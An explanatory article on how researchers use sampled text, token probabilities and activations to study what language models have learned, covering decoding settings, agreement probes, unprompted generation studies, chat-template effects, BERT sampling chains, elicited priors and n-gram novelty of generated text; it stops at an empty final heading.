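# Using generated text to interpret what a neural language model has learned

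## Text, probabilities and activations as evidence about a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. Developers train the network on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next.

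A network can learn a lot from guessing missing words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives examples of what it could learn, such as that dahlias are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and, from too many sentences of one kind, that professors are men. Because no one enters this information by hand and training doesn't produce a list of it, researchers have to find out by experiment what a particular model has learned. The oldest method, which still takes the fewest resources, is to have the model write something and study the text. Researchers with access to the network's internals may also study the numbers it computes while producing that text.

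### From a prompt to a sampled word

Given the prompt "So long and thanks for", software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. A series of layers then updates these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. From the final activation at the last position, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

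Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the next step with a vocabulary reduced to four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The results are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, so "all" gets a probability of 3.32/7.5, or .44.

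The program then has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so it produces the same text every time from the same prompt, and that text is usually rather dull and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again. After "all", the most probable token is "the", at .77. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A continuation is the text that a model produces, or could produce, after a prompt.

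Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

where u_i is the logit of token i. A T below 1 stretches the gaps between logits and favours the leaders, while a T above 1 flattens everything. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, works by cutting. It keeps the most probable tokens, from the top down, until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales what remains. With p at .9 in the toy case, "all" and "the" make .77, which falls short; "your" brings the total to .92, and "that" goes.

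| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 10 | Top-p .9 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 | .27 | .48 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 | .26 | .36 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | .00 | .24 | .16 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | .00 | .23 | 0 |

Improbable tokens are cut because a real vocabulary has a long tail of odd ones, which together turn up often enough to spoil sentences even though each is unlikely. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* illustrate this with the prompt "The city of Paris is". Plain sampling continues it with "accordion Tuesday gravel", while top-p sampling at .9 continues it with a remark about architecture.

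These sampling settings are part of any experiment that uses generated text as evidence. The model gives "that" an 8 per cent chance of coming next after the toy prompt, but a person could read a million continuations sampled at top-p .9 and never see it there, because the sampler excludes it.

### Reading samples, from Shannon to Karpathy

People were sampling text from statistical models to show what the models contained before neural language models existed. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) includes six short samples of artificial English, each from a more detailed statistical model than the last. Letters drawn with equal probability gave "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". A model with the right frequencies for pairs of letters gave "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE". The sixth model, which used the frequencies with which one word follows another, produced stretches like "attack on an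 English writer that the character of this".

Shannon built his models himself, so he knew exactly what each one contained. He observed that their samples held together over about twice the range that the model took into account. For example, a model of letter pairs produced four-letter runs that would fit into good English. Generated text can therefore make a model appear to contain more than it does, even when the model is only a table of letter pairs.

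A neural network has no such table to check against. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character, then read samples of their output to see what they had learned. These networks, an older design, read text one step at a time and carry a running state forward. One trained on Wikipedia's source text opened and closed its brackets correctly and nested its tags in the right order. Another, trained on an algebraic geometry textbook, opened a proof but closed it as a lemma, which Karpathy attributed to the distance between the two commands. He also sampled from a network every hundred steps while it trained on *War and Peace*. At step 100 it produced gibberish with spaces, at 500 it could spell "we" and "His", and by about 2,000 it produced names and quotations.

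His samples also show the effect of temperature. At a temperature close to zero, a network trained on the essays of the investor Paul Graham kept repeating "they were all the same thing that was a startup". This repetition doesn't show that the network had learned only that phrase.

Karpathy also looked at single cells in the network's running state. One was active inside web addresses and quiet outside them, and another tracked quotation marks. About 5 per cent of the cells seemed to do something a person could name. He called his conclusions slightly hand-wavy, which is fair because he had picked out the cells by eye.

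### What each kind of evidence contains, and who can get it

Samples, token probabilities and activations differ first in how much information they contain. A single sample from the toy model is one word. To estimate the probability of "that" from samples, a researcher would have to draw many and count; a hundred draws would give about 8 occurrences, give or take 3. Reading the probability directly takes one run of the network. Researchers can also use probabilities to score text that the model never wrote. For example, the probability of "all the" after the toy prompt is .44 × .77, or about .34. Logits add almost no information beyond the probabilities, because the differences between logits can be calculated from them (the natural logarithm of .44/.33 is about 0.3, the gap between the logits 1.2 and 0.9).

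A small network with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers computes 46,080 activations for a five-token prompt to produce one distribution over the next token. Much of this computation may leave no visible trace in the output. However, a researcher can't read a list of 768 numbers as they would a word, so they need some further method before activations count as evidence of anything.

Anyone with suitable hardware can get text, probabilities and activations from an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Some of these interfaces return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, others return only text, and none return activations.

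Researchers name their probing methods after the kind of evidence they use. A behavioural probe uses only the text or token probabilities that the model outputs for chosen inputs. An activation probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the activations. In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) divides the work on syntax in the same way, calling the two kinds "behavioural" and "representational" probes. Li also explains that the inputs need care because models do well on ordinary benchmarks partly through shortcuts, such as labelling two sentences a contradiction whenever one contains a negation. Inputs built on linguistic theory can prevent such shortcuts from working.

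### Base models and assistants

It also matters which model produced the text. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions like it. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a sensible continuation if the prompt looks like part of a list of exercises.

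Developers make an assistant by training the base model further, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or other models preferred one, and lately also on problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting model still predicts tokens, but with different probabilities. An assistant also works inside a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into system, user and assistant turns. The system turn comes first, and the user usually doesn't see it. In Anthropic's Claude, it is thousands of tokens long, so a short question typed into a chat window reaches the model at the end of a long prompt.

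A base model's continuations are fairly direct evidence of what it learned from its training text. But if an assistant never writes a certain thing, the cause might be the original training text, the later training or a line in the system prompt, and the generated text alone won't show which.

### Five things "learned" can mean

Someone who says a model has learned agreement between noun and verb might mean that it has picked up a regularity of language, a fact, or a tendency to write certain things. They could also mean that it has an internal representation, a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that later computation can use, or even a mechanism that does use it. A model can have some of these without the others, and Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews work on agreement that shows where this happens.

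The standard test sentence is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The subject, "keys", is plural, but the noun just before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher gives the model the opening words and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the feature being tested. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that a recurrent network had an error rate of 6.78 per cent on this task, but did much worse than chance when four distracting nouns came before the verb, as if it were matching the verb to the nearby nouns. By 2019, Goldberg had found that BERT, a small model of the newer transformer design, was almost perfect on the same task however many distractors there were. Gulordava and colleagues had meanwhile turned the sentences into nonsense by replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical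 form, and even recurrent networks lost only a little accuracy. This is good evidence that the networks had learned the grammatical regularity, since remembering which words go together doesn't help with nonsense.

A language model's answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical is poor evidence of whether it has learned to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 this question about sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena. The answers were better than chance but often wrong, leaned towards yes and changed when the question was repeated. Hu and colleagues then arranged the same sentences in minimal pairs and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to them. The models scored at or near the ceiling on most of the phenomena. The exception was sentences with clauses nested in the middle,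 on which people also do no better than chance. Millière points out that answering the direct question requires additional abilities, such as understanding what "grammatical" means. A model could also conceivably recite the textbook rule correctly but still assign a higher probability to the wrong verb.

Passing a minimal-pair test doesn't show how often a model will write the correct form. If a model gives "are" a probability of .8 and "is" .2 where "are" is correct, it passes the test. Yet it writes the wrong verb in about one in five continuations sampled at temperature 1, and in none under greedy decoding. Error-free samples are also weak evidence about hard cases. Large models rarely make grammatical mistakes in free text, but this could be partly because they seldom put a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb.

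All of this evidence concerns outputs, and many different internal processes could produce the same outputs. In a university lecture, *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, Mueller (2026) describes a toy program that correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative by using a short list of keywords. It would also label "I didn't love it" positive. More and better test sentences would expose the keyword list, but they wouldn't show how a program that passed them worked internally. Millière accordingly holds that behavioural experiments generally don't support strong conclusions about how a model represents what it responds to.

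Researchers study a model's representations by examining its activations. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the activations of a recurrent network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, provided the probe hasn't learned to work out the answer itself. It doesn't show that the network uses the information. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed such information from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found that properties a probe detects easily can matter little to the model's predictions.

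Evidence for a mechanism therefore has to come from changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's output. Giulianelli's group took sentences on which their network had chosen the wrong verb, adjusted the activations so that the probe's reading moved towards the correct number, and found that the network's choices improved. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased number information from BERT's activations, and its subject-verb agreement got worse. In 2024, Marks and colleagues went further and traced most of the procedure that Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, uses for agreement. Early layers detect the number of the main subject, other components register the start of a distracting phrase and carry the number across to its end, and the last layers raise the probability of the matching verb form. Fewer than a hundred components accounted for a large share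 of the model's behaviour on the task. Some current models are more than ten thousand times the size of Pythia-70M, however, and may not use the same procedure.

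## Drawing text from a model with little or no prompt

To see which subjects and phrases a model produces unprompted, researchers give it almost no text to continue, draw many samples and count what appears. They keep the prompt this short because a model asked about gardening will write about gardening, whatever else it has learned. The opening words, chat template and sampling settings still affect the text, so it is hard to avoid influencing the result.

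### Thirty-six neutral openings

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) sampled from 16 open-weight models in this way. The models come from four families (OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) and range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 36 openings that mention no subject, six in each of six styles: conversational phrases ("Actually,"), introductions to reasoning ("Let's break this down."), phrases that sound like the start of an article ("This study analyzes"), vague wishes to talk about something, vague questions, and punctuation alone.

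For each sample, a program picked one opening at random and passed it to the model without a chat template, so the model's entire input might be the word "Actually" and a comma. The model continued until it produced an end marker or reached the 4,096-token limit. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p was 0.9. Each model produced 16,000 samples, for a total of 256,000.

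Some texts ended up repeating a phrase, and Kwon and Zou cut these off where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models under study, then labeled each text with a broad category, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as topology. It generated the labels instead of choosing them from a list. Kwon and Zou left out 9,682 texts (3.8%) that the model could not label.

A model that labels its own output might favour some categories, so Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled 32,768 of the texts. Any two of the three labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of these texts, and all three agreed on 63%. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology.

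### What the models wrote about

The texts covered 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, including cooking, archaeology and fashion. Even so, each family had clear favourites.

| Family | Models | Mathematics and programming | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
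| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics 24.6%. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its developers trained it on a lot of exam material. Claude judged the levels in the last column. When Gemini graded the texts instead, the families differed less, but GPT-OSS still wrote the most difficult material.

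The differences are large enough to identify a model's family from a single text. Kwon and Zou trained a simple classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. It identified the correct family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Random guessing among the 16 models would pick the exact model about 6% of the time.

The source of the favourites is less clear. Kwon and Zou point to the training data, which probably contain a lot of mathematics and code. But none of the 16 models is a base model. Both GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, and the checkable problems that developers use in later training tend to come from mathematics and programming. That training could account for much of the 51.7%. Samples from the GPT-OSS base models would help settle this, but OpenAI has not released them.

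The subjects a model writes about most often also don't show what it is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any family, yet Kwon and Zou report that it is not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. They give no scores, and the benchmark paper they cite is from 2023, two years before GPT-OSS came out. Still, the general point is sound, because how often a model writes about a subject unprompted is different from how well it answers questions about that subject. A model's activations can even contain an answer that never appears in its samples.

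### How precise the percentages are

If a share p comes from n independent samples, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 27% and 16,000 samples, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 16,000), or 0.0035. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about ±0.7 percentage points. The GPT-OSS figure of 27.1% pools about 32,000 samples from two models, so its margin is about ±0.5 points. The gap between DeepSeek's 4.6% for religion and Qwen's 2.6% is therefore much too large to be due to chance.

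This margin covers only the random variation in sampling from these particular openings. Kwon and Zou found that article-like openings led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings, announcements of reasoning and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming. Suppose that the share of programming varied across openings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). The average over 36 openings, used as an estimate for neutral openings in general, would then have a margin of 1.96 × 15 / √36, or about 5 points. Reducing that margin would require more openings, because it wouldn't shrink with more samples from the same 36.

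Kwon and Zou checked part of this by randomly splitting the openings into two halves, each with three openings from every style, and comparing the topics that each half produced. Over ten splits, the average difference was 0.064 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). So the exact wording matters little within a style, although a seventh style might still have given different shares. Labelling also adds error, and when labellers disagree about a quarter of the texts, the decimal in 27.1% doesn't mean much.

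Samples can also give an upper limit on the probability of an outcome that never appeared in them. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.003, that chance is about 5%. An outcome that never appeared in 1,000 samples may therefore still have a probability of about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 occurrences a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. In general, the limit is about 3/n, so for 16,000 samples it is about 0.02%.

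The limit only applies to text drawn with the same sampling settings. Suppose top-p sampling at 0.9 discards 5% of the probability at each step on average. A 20-token text drawn without top-p would then have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of containing at least one token that top-p would have ruled out. Most such tokens are odd word choices, but a rare subject whose usual first words are all improbable could never appear in text drawn with top-p. To study rare outcomes, it is better to turn top-p off and accept some nonsense, or to read the token probabilities directly.

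### Texts that get stuck

Kwon and Zou call a text degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repeats make up at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of the texts met this definition; the rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of these degenerate texts, the repetition continued until the model reached its token limit.

Degenerate, repetitive text can be informative, though researchers usually throw it away. GPT-OSS mostly repeated bits of formatting, such as an empty code block. More than a quarter of the degenerate texts from GPT-OSS and Qwen contained polite phrases like "let me know" or "feel free to", compared with 0.6% of those from DeepSeek. These phrases suggest that training as an assistant still affects what a model writes without a template or user. Degenerate text can also expose personal information, as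 when one Llama text repeated links to real Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Top-p sampling probably helps keep the loops going. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a model tends to give its next word a very high probability. If that probability is above 0.9, top-p sampling discards every other token, so the loop cannot end at that token. Without top-p, even a 2% chance of leaving the loop at each token would end it after about 50 tokens on average. The 6.8% therefore depends partly on top-p sampling, and comparing models on this measure requires using the same sampling settings for all of them.

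### What the chat template changes

Kwon and Zou left out the chat template because, with it, the models responded to the openings as if they were unclear requests. When a model received "Let's think step by step." as a user's message, its reply tended to be a question about what the user wanted to think through. Kwon and Zou also had fourteen models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

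In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how templates affect the variety of responses from five assistants, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same instructions with its full template and as plain text, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For the story tasks, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and calculated how far apart the responses were in meaning. On one set of short stories, the average distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without. Across the five models and nine tasks, responses to plain text were more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they requested a random news item 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced overwhelmingly science news, while the plain one also produced sport, health and politics.

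Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues replaced its special markers with meaningless ones, and in another version kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both versions gave less variety than the bare instruction. The template also narrowed the model's choice of next token early in the response. They attribute this to the models having seen the layout so often while being trained as assistants that the layout alone narrows their range of responses.

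Whether to keep the template depends on what the researcher wants to know. The template is always present when people use an assistant, so samples meant to show what users will see should include it. Without it, an assistant gets input that was rare in its later training, and its text reflects neither normal use nor the original training text alone. A base model avoids this problem, but getting a particular kind of text from one can be hard. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B would hardly write a poem on request until they marked the turns as user and assistant.

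### How long an opening matters

If the influence of the opening wore off, a researcher could discard the first few hundred tokens of each sample and study the rest. Two studies from 2026 measured how fast this influence fades.

Marklová and colleagues had the base Llama model write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then ran the same poems through the model after a different prompt and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. The average change was 0.010 after a reworded request for the poem and 0.034 after a prompt that presented the poem as something to rate. The effect of the rating prompt was largest at the start and, according to the curve they fitted, fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. They repeated the test on four other models. In all five, the rating prompt had a larger effect than the reworded request,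 and in two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the two effects never closed.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, put the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the model's activations at each position. Since the text was the same, any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size when t grows tenfold. It shrank at about the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or differed in one word, though it started larger for the unrelated sentences.

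The fading has to do with attention, the operation by which each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The prompt stays the same length while the text grows, so its share of the attention shrinks. When Xiang boosted the attention to the prompt to compensate, most of the fading stopped. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions on the network, the difference must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. For trained models, this limit is too loose to be informative at the text lengths Xiang measured, up to about 2,000 tokens. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Xiang didn't measure fading in any assistants.

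The results differ when the model writes the continuation itself. Xiang drew 32 continuations from each prompt and trained a classifier to identify which of two prompts a short stretch of text came from. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in wording, detail or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for a small Qwen model and 84% for a small Pythia model, compared with 50% for guessing. The language lasted because the model kept continuing text that was already in that language. However, some of the Qwen texts switched to another language, mostly Chinese.

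A subject could persist in the same way, although Xiang didn't test this. If "This study analyzes" leads to a paragraph about a drug trial, that paragraph can keep the next one on the same subject, even without any direct influence from the opening. Discarding the first few hundred tokens then wouldn't remove the opening's effect, and a sample of 4,000 tokens would be closer to one draw of a subject than to many.

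### Sampling from a model that fills gaps

Discarding the early results works better when the sampler can go back and change any word. Researchers have used this kind of sampling on BERT, which has no left-to-right distribution. BERT was trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Multiplying a left-to-right model's next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. BERT only provides the probability of one word given all the others, and its training doesn't guarantee that these predictions are consistent with a single distribution over sentences.

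Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, got sentences out of it with the following procedure:

1. Start with a sentence of a fixed number of tokens.
2. Pick one position at random and mask the token there.
3. Draw a new token from BERT's probabilities for that position, given the rest of the sentence.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In one of their chains, "food was running short, and winters were colder" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". Picking the positions at random is important because a chain that visits them in a fixed order settles into a stable distribution that may depend on the order. Bengio and colleagues proved in 2014 that random choice leads to only one stable distribution, which approaches the true distribution of the training text as the separate predictions become accurate.

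The first sentences in a chain still resemble the one it started from, so Yamakoshi and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 epochs as burn-in, where an epoch is about one update for each token in the sentence. Neighbouring sentences are also too alike to count as separate samples, so they then kept only one sentence every 500 epochs, an interval known as the lag. Some chains also got stuck. Once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", no single word of the name is likely to change while the other two stay, and some chains kept the same sentence for 5,000 epochs. They therefore gave each chain a 1 in 1,000 chance at each epoch of going back to a row of masks and burning in again.

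Across 5,000 generated sentences of 11 tokens each, the ranking of words by frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text, where 1 would mean an identical order. An earlier method, which also accepts or rejects each change according to how well the whole sentence scores under BERT, reached only 0.48. The best-scoring sentences were often repetitive or full of fixed names, so a sampler that favours high scores gives a less representative picture of the model.

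About a thousand people also rated sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Short sentences from the random-order chains scored about 10 points below sentences from Wikipedia and 15 points above those from the scoring method. Some of the odd sentences contain mistakes that few test designers would have thought to look for, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." The method is limited because every sentence in a chain has the same number of tokens. For left-to-right models, ordinary sampling is simpler and doesn't need a burn-in.

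### Why such a chain settles at the prior

The idea for these chains comes from serial reproduction experiments in psychology, which resemble the game of Telephone. Each person passes on a message they only partly caught, filling in the rest with what they expect. After enough people, the message reflects those expectations more than the original. In probability theory, expectations held before seeing any evidence are called a prior.

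A small example shows why this works. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner starts by giving A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. In each round, the current hypothesis produces one piece of evidence, which points to that hypothesis 80% of the time. A new learner sees only the evidence, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and draws the next hypothesis at random according to them.

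If the evidence points to A, the learner gives A a probability of

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903

If it points to B, the probability of A is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368

When the current hypothesis is A, the evidence points to A 80% of the time, so the chance that the next hypothesis is also A is 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368, or 0.796. When the current hypothesis is B, the chance of moving to A is 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or 0.475. If a share x of many chains is at A, the share one round later is 0.796x + 0.475(1 − x). The share stays constant only when x is 0.475/0.679, or 0.70, which is the learners' prior. If all the chains start at B, the share at A is 0.475, 0.628, 0.677 and 0.693 after the first four rounds.

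The example also shows how the method can fail. If the evidence is right 99% of the time, each learner mostly copies the previous one, and after 12 rounds the share of chains at A is only 0.31 among those that started at B. A more serious problem arises if learners always choose the more probable hypothesis instead of drawing at random. They then choose whichever hypothesis the evidence points to, and the share at A settles at 0.5, although the prior for A is still 0.7.

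### Chains of questions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains on GPT-4. To estimate its prior for male lifespans, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and had it predict how old he would live to be. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted one for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1 and took the final predictions as GPT-4's prior. Each prompt left out the earlier rounds, and the model's weights never changed.

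Zhu and Griffiths did the same for five other everyday quantities, including the running times of films and the baking times of cakes. In all six cases, the most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people, as far as they could tell by comparing graphs. The distributions differed most for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 judged better. To check the method, they elicited a prior about the strength of causes and used it to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions. For causes that prevent something, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the answers, compared with 0.72 for a prior that treats every strength as equally likely. For causes that produce something, the elicited prior raised the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.86.

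Their result for coins was stranger. They told GPT-4 how many of 10 flips had come up heads, had it predict the number in another 100, and used the prediction to simulate 10 flips for the next round. Most chains ended close to 0% or 100% heads. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 expects a typical coin to land the same way nearly every time. Experiments with people had given a similar result.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a model just repeats the proportion it sees, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next 10 flips, simulated at that rate, might contain 6 heads or 8, so the number drifts from round to round. Once it reaches 0 or 10 it stays there, so every chain eventually ends at one of those extremes. The procedure itself therefore creates a final distribution that looks like a prior.

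The two explanations predict different effects of the starting point. If a chain samples correctly, its final distribution doesn't depend on where it started. If the model repeats proportions, the share of chains ending at all heads equals the average proportion of heads at the start. Cui and Yu therefore ran the coin chains from different starting values on six models. GPT-4o mini behaved like a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and none of these distributions was concentrated at the two extremes. The distributions from both Claude models centred on fair coins. For lifespans, all six models settled on similar distributions, which supports that part of Zhu and Griffiths' results. Cui and Yu didn't test the GPT-4 model that produced the original coin result, so it's still unclear which explanation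 applies to that model.

Passing this test isn't enough to show that a chain has found the prior. GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, wherever it started. Cui and Yu attribute this to GPT-4o avoiding the answer 0, which left 100% as the only extreme where a chain could get stuck. Likewise, the learners who always choose the more probable hypothesis settle at 0.5 from any start. A further check is to send the same prompt many times. After seeing 7 heads in 10 flips, a learner that began with no preference and drew its answers at random would make predictions for 100 flips that typically differed from their average by more than 10 heads. If a model answers 70 nearly every time, it isn't sampling in the way the method requires.

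## Comparing generated text with the training text

When a model generates a correct sentence, it may have composed it from what it learned about English or copied it from its training text. A copied sentence is poor evidence that the model has learned grammar, since it could have memorised the sentence whole. Researchers therefore search the training text for pieces of the generated text to distinguish copying from generalisation.

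### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not appear in the training text. Suppose a model's whole training text is "The cat sat on the mat. The dog slept on the sofa." and the model generates "The dog sat on the mat."

| n | n-grams in the generated sentence | Absent from the training text | Novelty |
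|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | "dog sat" | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | "the dog sat", "dog sat on" | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | "the dog sat on", "dog sat on the" | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | both | 100% |

The sentence is new, although its last four words come straight from the training text.

It is hard to say whether 67% is high or low without a comparison. People also repeat each other, and lawyers repeat whole clauses. A larger training text also contains more short sequences by chance. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which is the novelty of human text of the same length and kind that the model didn't train on. If the model's text is less novel than the baseline, it repeats the training text more than new human text does.

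### RAVEN

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compares generated text with the training text using a set of analyses called RAVEN. It covers four models. A recurrent network, a transformer, and Transformer-XL, which combines the two designs, were trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. The fourth model, GPT-2, was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model generated a continuation of about 1,000 words for each of 1,000 held-out passages, choosing each token from the 40 most probable. The baseline was the human-written text that followed each passage.

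The models' text had a smaller share of new word pairs and triples than the human-written Wikipedia baseline. About 6% of the word pairs in the baseline did not appear in the training text, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For triples, the figures were 31% and 17% to 22%. For sequences of more than about six words, the models' text was slightly more novel than the human text.

The results for sentence structure were similar. McCoy and colleagues labelled every word with its part of speech and looked for each sentence's full sequence of labels in the training text. The sequence was new in 74% to 77% of the Wikipedia models' sentences and 75% of the human ones. A long sequence of labels is likely to be new whoever wrote it, so the match with the human baseline is more informative than the high percentage. Single grammatical links, such as "dog" as the subject of "sat", were new 7%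 to 8% of the time in the models' text and 13% of the time in the human text. The models seem to have built new sentences largely from pairs of words that were already linked in the same way in the training text.

The models also copied long passages, and some of GPT-2's samples reproduced more than 1,000 words in a row. All three Wikipedia models wrote out the same 100-word passage from articles about the Boat Race, a yearly rowing contest. Their training text includes 159 articles about the race, and the passage occurs 56 times in it.

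The best evidence of generalisation came from words that GPT-2 invented. Because it generates text in pieces of words, it can produce words that were not in its training text, such as "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". McCoy and colleagues checked the invented words by hand and judged 96% well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text. GPT-2 used the right ending for 72 of 74 new plurals, but it also wrote "752th" instead of "752nd". It did worse on meaning. For example, it gave a device's weight as 1,240 pounds, or 735 kilograms, when 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms. When it introduced a new acronym along with the full name, the letters matched the name 28% of the time, compared with 81% in human text.

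An odd word in generated text may also appear in the training text, so researchers can't assume it is new. McCoy and colleagues found a mistaken regular form, such as "becomed", in GPT-2's training text for every one of the 92 basic irregular verbs in English.

### A larger corpus and a cleaner baseline

Three years later, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the n-gram part on the Pythia models and their training text, the Pile (334 billion tokens). They first used the Pile's held-out documents as a baseline, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared in it in full. They therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

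Against this baseline, RAVEN's pattern reversed. In text from Pythia-12B, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93% and 98%. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the reversal. RAVEN's choice among 40 tokens could also have contributed, because it favours familiar sequences. So could RAVEN's baseline, which came from the same collections as the training text and so may also have contained duplicates.

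Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 cut Pythia-12B's ten-token novelty from 93% to 71%. Larger Pythia models also generally copied longer runs from the training text than smaller ones did.

### Searching trillions of tokens

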